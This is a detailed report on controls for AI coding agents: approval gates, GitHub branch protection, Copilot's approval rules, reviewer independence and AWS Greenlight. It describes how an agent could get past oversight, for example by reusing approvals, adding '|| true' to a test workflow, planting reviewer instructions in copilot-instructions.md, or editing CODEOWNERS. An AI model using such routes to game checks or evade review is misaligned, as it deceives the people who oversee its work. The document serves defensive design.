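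In a later version, an agent could reuse an approval. The system blocked 77.8% of these attempts at first, and all of them after Jing made each approval valid for a single use. The executor now records that use itself, so a failure in another part of the system can't make an old approval valid again. The problem hadn't been visible in the logs because each reuse looked like an ordinary approved action.

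Another fault made the system look safer than it was. A programming error caused it to refuse every request of certain kinds, and the totals counted these refusals as strictness. A company that tests a gate only with attacks would count this kind of error as a success, so the test also needs to include ordinary tasks.

Jing wrote the test cases before trying any version and didn't adjust them afterwards, which guards against picking easy ones. But Jing then fixed the faults these tests exposed in the system and reported scores on the same tests. New attacks written by someone else might well succeed more often.

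### Models told to ask for approval

Telling a model to get approval before doing anything dangerous is simpler than building these controls, but it worked poorly in Jing's test. Jing gave that instruction to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, then asked each to rule on 150 of the cases, five times each. The models permitted 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations (349 of 447 usable answers) and 94.7% of the disguised ones.

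These figures seem to count a request for confirmation as permission, as the other main results do. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, so it scored 100% on dangerous operations, but it asked for confirmation in 32.7% of all its cases. The instruction told it to ask, and a person might then have said no. The 78.1% is best read as the result when only the agent answers the question, not as the share of operations the models would have gone ahead with unprompted.

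The models' inconsistency is harder to dismiss, because Jing used the setting that should make a model's answers vary least. Even so, all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. A manager who tests such an instruction once and sees the model ask for approval can't assume it will ask next time. The models also asked for confirmation on ordinary, harmless tasks, Claude Opus 5 in 28.0% of its answers and DeepSeek's model in 62.7%.

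Jing's gate always gives the same answer for the same action under the same rules. It uses no model calls, whereas the models cost an average of $0.22 per decision. The attack rates are less directly comparable, because the models were tested on only a sample of the gate's cases.

### Log records lost under simultaneous writing

The remaining fault was in the log, where the system records each decision, execution and result. When Jing ran the test cases one at a time, the log was complete for the three most developed variants. When Jing had several programs write to it at once, 9.66% of the records disappeared with two programs, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. Twelve lines were also damaged, and the software that read the log skipped damaged lines without reporting them.

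Jing fixed this by adding a lock that makes each program wait its turn and by saving each record to disk before continuing. No records were lost in five repetitions with up to eight programs, though each write took about 4.5 times as long.

The loss matters for single-use approvals because Jing's executor checks this log to see whether an approval has already been used. If two executors write at the same moment and the record of one refund disappears, the approval for that refund will still look unused, and the customer could be paid twice.

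## Protected branches and the rules on who may approve

GitHub already has a gate and an executor, so a company that keeps its code there doesn't have to build them as Jing did. Programmers work on branches, which are separate versions of the code that they can later combine. The company releases its software from one branch, usually called main. If main is unprotected, anyone with write access can push (upload) a change straight into it. Once an administrator protects main, GitHub rejects direct pushes. A programmer or agent has to push to another branch and open a pull request, and GitHub merges the change into main only if it meets the administrator's conditions.

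The pull request is a staged write, the conditions for merging it are the gate, and GitHub is the executor. Software teams adopted this arrangement long before they had agents, to make programmers read one another's code. It relies on two accounts belonging to two people, so GitHub has had to write special rules for its own agent.

### The conditions for a merge

Administrators set most of the conditions in a ruleset, which is a group of rules for chosen branches. GitHub's older branch protection settings offer much the same choices:

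- Every change needs a pull request. This applies to other software as well as to people. Honeydew, a data-software vendor, warns customers that its own direct edits to the branch stop working too.
- A pull request needs a certain number of approvals, and its author's approval doesn't count.
- Changes to certain paths need approval from a named owner. The list of owners is usually in a file called CODEOWNERS. If several owners match a path, Charlie Labs, which sells a coding agent, notes that approval from any one of them is enough.
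- Automated checks, such as the billing tests, have to pass.
- New commits (saved sets of changes) cancel earlier approvals. GitHub then requires a fresh review before the merge.
- Someone other than the person who pushed the latest commits has to approve them. *Code Review*, a guide to these settings, recommends this to stop an author adding unreviewed changes after an approval.
- A bypass list names the people and programs that the ruleset doesn't bind.

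For the billing service, the company might require one approval and passing tests, and make the database team the owner of all migration files.

### The billing fix from branch to merge

Suppose an engineer assigns the billing bug to Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's own coding agent. GitHub builds several limits into the product, and they apply at different points on the way to main:

1. The engineer assigns the issue, which she can do only if she has write access. GitHub doesn't show the agent comments from people without that access, and it filters out hidden text. A customer's complaint can still reach the agent if the engineer copies it into the issue.
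2. Copilot writes the fix on a new branch whose name begins with `copilot/`. It can't push to any other branch. Each commit names Copilot as the author and the engineer as co-author, and links to a log of the session.
3. Copilot scans its code for security flaws and leaked passwords, and gets a second opinion from Copilot code review, a separate GitHub product. Its pull request stays a draft until a person marks it as ready. In Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*, a training unit, the agent leaves even the opening of the pull request to the person.
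4. The tests wait. They run in a workflow, a series of automated commands, and GitHub doesn't start any workflow until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows".
5. The engineer reads the fix and approves it, but her approval doesn't count. As GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* puts it, "another reviewer must approve the pull request".
6. A colleague approves. He then notices that the fix rounds some charges incorrectly and has Copilot correct it. The new commit cancels his approval, so he reads the correction and approves again.
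7. One of them merges the pull request, since Copilot can't.

The click in step 4 protects the company from the agent but not from the engineer who requested the work. GitHub requires only that the person who clicks has write access, so the engineer can do it herself. This makes the click a weaker control than the approval in step 5.

### Why the requester counts as an author

The engineer decided what the code should do, even though Copilot wrote it. If her approval counted, she could get any change into main by asking Copilot for it and approving the result. She might do this dishonestly, but more often she'd misunderstand the bug, describe it wrongly in the issue, and approve a fix that matched her description. A colleague who reads the customers' complaints himself is more likely to notice the mistake.

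GitHub says the rule "maintains the expected controls" on approvals. In its advice to large companies, GitHub describes the person who started the agent as the agent's first-line reviewer and co-author, and says whoever approves the pull request shares responsibility for the result.

During the agent's preview in 2025, GitHub told requesters that they couldn't approve these pull requests at all. According to GitHub's more recent documentation, they can approve, but their approval doesn't count towards the required approvals. The change doesn't affect whether a pull request can be merged, though a requester's approval now leaves a record that she read the code.

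An agent can also start on a schedule or in response to an event, without anyone requesting that particular piece of work. GitHub attributes the work to whoever created the automation and bars that person from approving it.

GitHub applies the rule to the user who asked Copilot to create the pull request, but not to a reviewer who later asks Copilot for changes. In step 6, the colleague told Copilot how to correct the rounding and then approved the correction. He was both author and approver of that part, although the engineer could still read it. GitLab has a broader option that bars anyone who added commits from approving, but whether it covered the colleague would depend on whose name the agent's commits were under.

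### Agents that use other accounts

GitHub can apply its special rule because it runs Copilot and knows who asked for the work. GitHub doesn't know this about an agent the engineer runs on her laptop.

If an agent opens a pull request under a developer's login, GitHub records her as the author and doesn't let her approve it. A colleague has to approve it instead, so the approval count is correct even though GitHub has no record that an agent was involved. But the agent also has her other permissions, so it can approve a colleague's pull request, and GitHub will record this as a person's approval even if nobody has read the code. The agent may also push commits to a pull request that somebody else opened. Because the developer isn't the author of that pull request, she can approve her own agent's work unless the company requires someone else to approve the latest push.

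Giving the agent its own account makes the log clearer but can make the count of independent approvals wrong. The project agentteamland has one active maintainer, and Claude currently works under his account. GitHub won't let him review those pull requests because he is their author. The project's documentation describes a separate account for Claude as future work and says it would make him available as a reviewer. GitHub would then count his approval of work he had requested, although it doesn't count such approvals when the agent is Copilot.

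Letting an engineer approve changes she told Claude to make through a bot account suits a maintainer who is guarding against Claude's mistakes. In a company that is guarding against its own engineers, it lets her get around the approval rule. GitHub has no setting that links an ordinary bot account to the person who instructs it. Requiring two approvals helps, as long as the engineer doesn't control two accounts that can approve.

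### How GitHub has loosened the rules

GitHub has relaxed its limits on Copilot in stages, each optional. At first, it disabled Copilot in any repository with a rule the agent couldn't comply with, such as one requiring signed commits. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) announced that administrators could instead exempt Copilot while keeping the rule for people. According to GitHub, Copilot now signs its commits, so it no longer needs an exemption from that requirement, but the option is still available.

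An exemption covers every rule in the ruleset, so it can be wider than an administrator intends. Honeydew therefore advises customers to put the approval rule and the automated check in separate rulesets, so that its software can bypass the check but not the approval. Exempting Copilot is less risky than exempting most agents because Copilot can't merge or push to main even when exempt, while another vendor's agent might be able to do both.

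The second change, in March 2026, concerns workflows. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* explains that Copilot is treated by default like an outside contributor to an open-source project. Testing a stranger's code means running it, often on a machine that holds passwords or a token for the repository. A planted instruction could lead Copilot to add a line that copies those passwords, and the line would run before anyone had approved the pull request.

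Waiting for approval also slows the agent down, because it can't find out whether its fix passes the tests until the workflow runs. Since March, repository administrators have been able to turn off the setting "Require approval for workflow runs". GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. A company that turns the setting off can reduce this risk by giving its test workflows a read-only token and no deployment keys.

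In September, GitHub began allowing Copilot to submit approvals that count towards the number a pull request requires, as described in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. Every Copilot review now also includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready, but this doesn't count as an approval. Copilot's approvals are off by default, and administrators can enable them for the whole enterprise, an organisation within it, or one repository. A repository administrator can also limit them to certain paths, such as documentation but not billing code. New commits cancel Copilot's approval as they would a person's.

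Anthropic has since released a similar product for GitHub repositories. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) describes its three parts. One reviews pull requests, another repairs them, and the third, Claude Approvals, can approve them. Claude Approvals follows a policy that the team writes in plain language and keeps in the repository. It can send some kinds of change to a person and approve the rest. If the team also turns on GitHub's auto-merge, a change can reach the main branch with no person involved.

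Anthropic argues that approval had become the bottleneck because Claude writes most of the code for its Claude Code team. It advises customers to start with one repository, in an observe-only mode. The case for automatic approval depends partly on how good the reviews are. Help Net Security reports in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) that Copilot's three levels of review caught an estimated 57% to 67% of the issues in GitHub's own tests. Even if a reviewer caught every issue, it would still be unclear whether it is a separate party.

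### Whether Copilot may approve Copilot's work

GitHub's documentation doesn't settle whether Copilot code review can give a counting approval to a pull request that Copilot cloud agent wrote.

In its account of the cloud agent's risks as of June 2026, GitHub said that a human must review and merge the agent's draft pull requests, and that the agent can't approve any pull request. That ban may not apply to code review, which is a different product and couldn't approve anything when GitHub wrote the account.

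The later documentation suggests that code review can approve the cloud agent's pull requests. In October, GitHub said that an approval, when enabled, satisfies the rule "the same way a teammate's approval would", and made no exception for code written by the cloud agent. GitHub has also announced that code review gives the cloud agent's pull requests a full review, and every review includes an approval assessment. GitHub shows the reviewer under its own account name, so the ordinary ban on approving one's own pull request may not apply.

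GitHub could enforce an exception without documenting it, so the lack of a documented exception doesn't prove that the action is allowed. An administrator can test this in a test repository, though the feature is in preview and the result might change.

If Copilot's approval counts, the engineer can assign the billing bug, have one Copilot product write the fix and another approve it, and merge the result herself. No other person would be involved, which is the situation GitHub meant to prevent by not counting the requester's own approval.

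Anthropic's training material says that separation of duties holds only if the branch requires a person's approval. It warns that requiring a set number of approvals isn't enough, because GitHub can count a bot's review, and it recommends requiring review from code owners. GitHub expects a code owner to be a person or a team, according to Extra CODEOWNERS, a project that aims to let chosen apps stand in for owners on routine changes. Its developers say it isn't ready for production use. Until a company adopts something like it, requiring code owner review is a more dependable way to ensure a person's approval than counting reviews, provided that no agent can use an owner's login and no bot account belongs to an owning team.

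### Files that govern their own approval

An agent that can propose changes to any file can propose changes to the files that control its own work. The danger depends on which version of those files GitHub uses to evaluate the pull request.

| What controls the merge | Where GitHub reads it | Setting that protects it |
|---|---|---|
| The workflow that runs the tests | The pull request's own branch | Require a workflow stored in another repository |
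| Instructions for Copilot code review | The pull request's own branch | Require a person's approval for every instruction file |
| The CODEOWNERS file | The branch that will receive the change | Give the file an owner, or name the team and paths in the ruleset |
| The rules themselves | The repository's, organisation's or enterprise's settings | Give the agent no administrator permission, and set the rules above the repository |

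Workflow files are the most familiar problem. If the billing tests fail, an agent can edit the workflow to report success anyway, for example by adding `|| true` to the test command. The edited workflow then checks the same pull request that changed it. @IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026) summarises GitHub's May 2026 guide for reviewers, which lists this trick as a warning sign. Reviewers should confirm that the workflow still runs on pull requests and that no step has become conditional.

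GitHub recommends that organisations use the ruleset rule "Require workflows to pass before merging" for their important workflows. The organisation can keep such a workflow in a repository that the agent can't write to, so the agent's pull request can't change the workflow's commands. The agent may still be able to edit the tests that the workflow runs.

The reviewer's instructions are a newer weakness. GitHub's Copilot code review reads its instructions from the branch under review, so that developers can test changes to them before merging. An agent could therefore change the refund code and, in the same pull request, add a line to `copilot-instructions.md` telling the reviewer to accept changes to refunds. Copilot also reads `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md`, `GEMINI.md`, `REVIEW.md` and any skills (instructions for particular tasks) in the repository.

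It isn't clear how often such a line would work. The agent couldn't easily hide it, because deleting it would take a new commit, which would cancel the approval. But the line only helps if a person looks at it, and letting Copilot approve is meant to reduce how often people look. GitHub recommends rulesets that require human review of changes to these files. The same protection makes sense for the policy file that Claude Approvals reads.

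Besides instructions, the author and reviewer can share a setup file. GitHub prepares the reviewer's environment with the cloud agent's file, `copilot-setup-steps.yml`, unless the repository has a `copilot-code-review.yml`. The cloud agent and the reviewer also use the same connections to outside tools. Giving the reviewer its own setup file, and giving both files a human owner, would make it harder for the agent to affect its reviewer.

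GitHub also excludes some files from Copilot's review, including logs, SVG images and package manifests such as `package.json`. A malicious package can do as much harm as malicious code, so these files need a human owner too if Copilot's approval can count.

### Protecting the list of owners

GitHub reads CODEOWNERS from the branch that will receive the change. An agent can't remove the database team from the file and escape its review in the same pull request. It could remove the team in one pull request, though, and change a migration in the next. The remedy is for the file to name an owner for itself. For the billing repository it might read:

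```
*                   @billing-team
/db/migrations/     @database-team
package.json        @platform-team
AGENTS.md           @platform-team
CLAUDE.md           @platform-team
GEMINI.md           @platform-team
REVIEW.md           @platform-team
/.github/           @platform-team
```

The first line covers every file that no later line matches, so every pull request needs a person's approval. Without that line, a change to an unowned file would need only the usual number of approvals, which Copilot may be able to satisfy. The last line covers the workflows, Copilot's instructions and setup files, and CODEOWNERS if the company keeps it in that folder. The list has no effect unless an administrator also turns on "Require review from Code Owners".

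A company can also keep the list where the agent can't edit it. GitHub's *December ‘25 enterprise roundup* (2025) announced that rulesets can require review by specific teams. Honeydew explains that the folder patterns then sit in the ruleset instead of in CODEOWNERS. An agent without administrator permission can't propose a change to them. CODEOWNERS is still needed to name an individual, or for a repository that belongs to a single user and has no teams.

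Google Cloud's *Manage pull request approvals with CODEOWNERS* describes a similar system for Secure Source Manager, in which a company can name approvers for files and directories and set different owners for different branches. For example, a team could let the billing engineers approve changes to a test branch but require the platform team's approval for the release branch. As on GitHub, the ownership file is part of the codebase, so it needs the same protection from an agent that can edit code.

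### Administrators and exemptions

How well these settings work depends on who can change or bypass them. GitHub says that repository owners and administrators can merge a pull request without an approving review. An agent using an administrator's login can do the same. It might also delete the rule, merge its change and put the rule back.

Several settings limit this:

- In the older branch protection settings, an administrator can select "Do not allow bypassing the above settings", which makes the rules apply to administrators too. In a ruleset, the equivalent is an empty bypass list.
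- A company can set its rules for the whole organisation or enterprise. GitHub says that an organisation's rulesets add to the enterprise's but never override them, so an agent with control of one repository can't remove rules set above it.
- An agent's token can omit the permission to administer the repository. The agent doesn't need it to fix a bug.

Reviews that block a change need protection as well. Suppose the colleague had requested changes to the billing fix instead of approving it. Main Branch, a newsletter about GitHub, reports that anyone with write access used to be able to dismiss such a review and unblock the merge. An administrator can now name the people, teams or apps allowed to dismiss reviews. A company that uses agents with write access should keep those agents off the list.

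Some companies will want to exempt one or two people from the rules for emergencies. GitHub advises enterprises to send their audit logs to a separate monitoring system and watch for agents trying to get around rulesets. The log has a field that marks whether an agent acted, but if an agent runs on a laptop under an engineer's login, its actions would presumably be logged as the engineer's. It's therefore safer to investigate every use of an exemption, whoever's name is on it.

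### Repositories with one maintainer

Branch protection rules cannot provide a second reviewer when a project has only one maintainer. agentteamland, which has one active maintainer, sets the number of required approvals to zero and allows administrators to bypass the rules. The project's reasoning is that requiring an approval would hold up every pull request for a day while it waited for another account to approve it. The pull request still documents the change, and the project plans to require one approval if a second maintainer joins.

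GitHub's rule for Copilot is awkward for a repository with only one maintainer. If he requires one approval and assigns the work to Copilot, his own approval doesn't count. He has to set the number of required approvals to zero, use an administrator's exemption, or let Copilot code review approve the change. The first two let him merge without recording any review, and the third may leave the decision to another Copilot product.

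The maintainer can check the agent better by giving it a separate account with write access but no administrator permission, requiring one approval, and keeping his own login off the machine where the agent runs. GitHub will count his approval, and the agent can't merge without it. Nobody checks the maintainer, so a project that handles money would still need a compensating control, such as an outside programmer who reads the month's merged changes.

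## How well human and AI reviewers check an agent's work

GitHub can block the billing fix from being merged until a colleague approves it, but it can't verify that he read the code. AuthorityLens, the method for counting how many parties an action needs, also gives full credit to a reviewer who approves everything. A second party's value depends on how many of the first party's mistakes it catches.

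### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes while fixing the bug, corrects 90 of them itself and misses ten. If a reviewer also misses 10% of defects, and which ones he misses has nothing to do with which ones the agent missed, he will overlook one of the ten. Only 1% of the original mistakes get through. In general:

share that gets through = P(author misses) × P(reviewer misses, given that the author missed)

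The second factor, the share of the agent's missed defects that the reviewer also misses, is hard to know. A reviewer who misses only 10% of all defects may still miss half of those the agent missed, because both find the same defects hard to see. If the agent also misses 10% of defects, then 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% get through, five times the 1% expected if their misses were independent. The table compares four hypothetical reviewers of the same agent.

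| Reviewer | Would miss, of all 100 defects | Misses, of the agent's ten | Defects that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and independent | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Careless but independent | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Careful, with some of the agent's blind spots | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Identical to the agent | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A careless reviewer can catch more of an agent's defects than a careful one who shares the agent's blind spots. A company therefore can't use a reviewer's score on a general test to judge how much that reviewer will improve a particular agent's work.

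People working separately share blind spots too. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of 27 programs that students at two universities wrote independently from one specification. Each program ran on a million test cases, and several failed on the same case far more often than independence would predict, because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. In the billing table, the three customers who really did buy twice look like the other 37, so a colleague who reads only that table will probably repeat the agent's mistake.

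### How people review agents' pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. By the end of the study, output per developer had reached 2.09 times the baseline. That raw figure includes the effects of other changes at the company, and the researchers' main estimate of the gain from using AI is 1.46 times.

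Human reviewers could not keep pace with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received written comments from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and reviewers handled most of the extra pull requests by approving them without comment.

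When a reviewer approves code without comment, the approval looks the same whether they read good code carefully or never opened the file.

Human review declined for the code people wrote as well as for the agents' code. He and his colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge.

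Studies of public repositories disagree about how much attention agents' work gets. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. Contributors who owned little of the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The pattern was the reverse for code written without AI. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than people's did. All five agents' pull requests also merged faster than people's, whereas He and colleagues found a delay. The difference may come from the tasks, since a simple average compares agents' small, well-defined jobs with people's large ones. He and colleagues tried to remove that effect.

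*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Human colleagues reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after adjusting for how much each contributor submits, so it seems to depend more on who uses AI than on how colleagues treat AI-written code. Human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request, which suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, though AI reviewers may now be making the routine comments first.

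### What flat revert rates can show

At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that developers merged stayed about the same, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly. These results don't establish that the missing human reviews had done little good.

The merge rate is weak evidence, because a reviewer who approves everything also keeps it high. The revert rate is better, because developers would have undone more changes if reviewers had begun to let through many faults that quickly broke something. He and his colleagues therefore read the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

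But developers can't revert faults that nobody notices, and they repair many of the others with a new change instead. If the billing fix credits three customers who were owed nothing, they probably won't complain, and nobody will revert it. A flat rate can also hide a growing number of faults. A company that merges 1,000 changes and reverts 20 has the same 2% rate as one that merges 3,100 and reverts 62. In the study, reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times the earlier level, while total pull requests rose to 1.8 times.

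Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than new features. The researchers had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether developers were clearing old bugs or repairing new code. As a rough check, they looked at the two weeks after a developer merged an AI-written change and found that the developer was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

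At least three explanations fit these results. The AI reviewers may have caught what human reviewers used to catch, human reviewers may rarely have stopped the kind of fault that leads to a revert, or unnoticed faults may be building up. A company could test these explanations by planting known defects in some changes and counting how many each reviewer finds.

### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

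A colleague who reviews a pull request makes one decision about a finished piece of work, while a coding agent may ask its user for dozens of decisions in an afternoon, such as whether it may run a command or edit a file. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of these permission prompts.

That approval rate alone doesn't show that people approve carelessly. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, and someone who approves everything without reading it would approve 100%. A developer would need to know how often users refuse the harmful requests, which the overall approval rate doesn't show.

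There is still good reason to expect reviewers' attention to fade. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, compares them to nurses responding to hospital alarms. In an interview with The Register, summarised in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he said that a nurse responds to every alarm on the first day, but after weeks of false alarms her discipline slips and she eventually misses a real emergency. He expects people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions to do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. He gives no measurements for agents, but the hospital problem is well known.

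### How accurate AI reviewers are

AI reviewers don't get tired, but they miss many problems, as GitHub's tests of Copilot code review showed. Anthropic uses a Claude model to judge Claude Code's actions in place of the user. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone further than its user wanted, the model missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The model wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, so it would interrupt people far less often than approval prompts do.

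Human reviewers may miss more bugs than AI reviewers do. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers tested models of the GPT-4 generation, which are now several years old. The models found more bugs in AI-written code than contractors paid to review it, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a model found about as many bugs as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms.

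These figures are averages over all defects, so they correspond to the first column of the table of invented reviewers. They don't measure whether an AI reviewer catches an AI author's mistakes, and there are two reasons to doubt that it does.

AI reviewers can favour their own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had models score their own summaries and summaries written by other models and by people. The models tended to rate their own summaries higher even where human judges saw no difference in quality. This self-preference grew stronger when the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better.

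A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using questions with checkable answers, including coding problems. Strong models favoured their own answers more than weak ones did, mostly because their answers were better. But strong models were also more inclined than weak ones to favour their own answers when those answers were wrong, which are the cases a reviewer needs to catch. Letting the models reason at length before judging made them less likely to favour their own wrong answers.

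The other reason is that different models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. (With four options, two models guessing among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.) Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, had more similar errors. So did larger and more accurate models, even across companies, and those are the models a firm would want as reviewers.

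The 60% figure can't be used directly in the formula because it covers only cases in which both models are wrong. It does suggest that a second model's agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In L3M, for example, the working model and its reviewer rarely disagreed about command-line calls. Nearly all the commands may have been fine, or both models may have missed the same faults.

### What a different model, prompt or kind of evidence adds

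A company can make its reviewer differ from its author in several ways, and some of them help more than others.

Using another company's model as the reviewer should remove the errors specific to one developer's training, and the reviewer can't recognise the author's work as its own. But errors common to strong models remain. In the billing case, two models that both treat rows with the same customer, amount and day as duplicates will agree about all 40 rows.

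Changing an AI reviewer's prompt takes almost no effort. Asking the reviewer to "find a reason why each of these charges might be genuine" directs its attention better than "check this fix". A fresh instance also starts without the material the author has read, so an instruction planted in a customer's complaint can't reach the reviewer unless someone passes it on. But rewording the prompt can't supply missing facts, such as which customers received two deliveries when the billing table doesn't show it.

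New evidence can show whether an agent's work is correct. With the delivery records, even a fairly weak reviewer would see that three of the customers had received two orders. Withholding some evidence from the reviewer can also help. Anthropic's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it that a bad action is reasonable.

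*Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes an AWS technique that pairs AI with automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to establish what a program can do. AWS says the technique finds rare bugs that the most advanced models miss. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but the reasoning behind it is sound. Someone who reads or tests code considers only some of the possible inputs, while a proof covers all of them, including the rare ones that break the program. However, a proof only shows that the program meets its specification. If the specification defines a duplicate charge wrongly, a program can be proved correct and still credit the wrong customers.

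### Amazon's case against repeated approval

Brandwine wants fixed controls to take over much of the work that companies now give to human approvers. According to The Next Web, Amazon puts three layers of policy around its agents. It prohibits certain destructive actions outright, sets a maximum level of privilege for each agent, and generates narrower permissions for each task. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, similarly argues in an essay summarised in Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’* that engineers should build systems that control the outcome whatever is running inside them.

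IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) reports a conference panel at which Francis deSouza of Google Cloud said that waiting for a person is too slow when an AI agent is attacking. Vodafone's security chief, Emma Smith, added that companies already rely least on the controls that depend on human behaviour. But David Boda, who holds a similar post at the Nationwide Building Society, said he would not let an agent lead his defences today. They were all talking about stopping attacks, where seconds matter, whereas a correction to 40 customers' bills can usually wait until someone has read it.

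Amazon also has money at stake. In *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, Hembree (2026) accepts that human reviewers' attention fades but notes that customers who drop human checks can run many more agents on AWS.

The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, citing the Financial Times, reports that after a series of outages Amazon required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon replied that only one incident directly involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent drew from an outdated internal wiki. A senior reviewer would have helped only if they knew or looked up what the wiki got wrong.

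AWS also gives customers more conventional advice than Brandwine's. On its security blog, it recommends requiring a person to approve coding agents' pull requests. Elsewhere, it suggests letting agents read without approval, requiring one reviewer for low-risk writes, and setting stricter approval rules for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. For routine operations, a reviewer can approve a pattern once and let later matching requests go ahead. AWS acknowledges that this changes the point at which people apply their judgement.

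### Who answers for the change

Responsibility is one reason to keep a person involved. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to name the people responsible for their agents and keep records of what the agents do, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026).

Brandwine agrees that a person must answer for what an agent does. If his agent writes a script that causes an outage, he says, the outage is his responsibility, and Amazon's logs record that the agent acted on his behalf. But he rejects the idea that someone must approve each step. IBM, which also wants human accountability, calls the human in the loop "liability laundering". The worry is that a company can put a tired employee at the end of the process, give her no realistic chance of catching a fault, and then blame her for it.

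Naming an owner gives her a reason to set the agent up carefully, but it doesn't add a second party who might catch her mistakes.

Randall Degges, of the software company Snyk, suggests a way to decide when to remove the human reviewer. A company logs the AI's decisions, has a person judge whether she would have made the same ones, and trusts the AI more as agreement approaches 100%. This method has the same weakness as the 93% figure. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, an AI that approves everything agrees with a perfect reviewer 99.9% of the time. The method also counts a mistake as a success if the person and the AI both make it.

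### What AWS Greenlight checks

At its re:Invent conference in December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that enforces rules on agents. In ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*, Garman argues for the service on the grounds that small error rates add up. He says an agent that goes wrong in 0.1% of steps has "about a 35%" chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. The exact figure is 36.8% (0.999^1000), assuming that errors are independent and the agent never corrects one.

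Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes how the service works:

1. Greenlight starts by denying the agent every tool and network destination. The team chooses which to allow.
2. A language model drafts rules from material that the team selects, such as written procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls.
3. Automated reasoning looks for rules that conflict and for ways the agent could still reach something outside its approved access.
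4. The team sees which scenarios and past calls a proposed rule would block, then accepts or rejects it.
5. Greenlight deploys the approved rules to a gateway or sandbox outside the agent, which checks every tool call and blocks those that break a rule.
6. Later, Greenlight can propose changes based on the agent's recent activity, and the team reviews those too.

Greenlight is a gate like Progent's, in which a model drafts the rules and a solver checks them. The agent can't change the gate's decision by arguing or by trying repeatedly. In its announcement, quoted in TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'*, AWS says agents with Greenlight "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks".

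Bice, also of AWS, is more careful in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, saying that the proof covers only the rules and system the customer has specified and modelled, and that Greenlight is one of several tools. If the service finds a way to break a rule, it shows the team an example. Otherwise, the rule holds within the model, though the customer may still have chosen the wrong rule.

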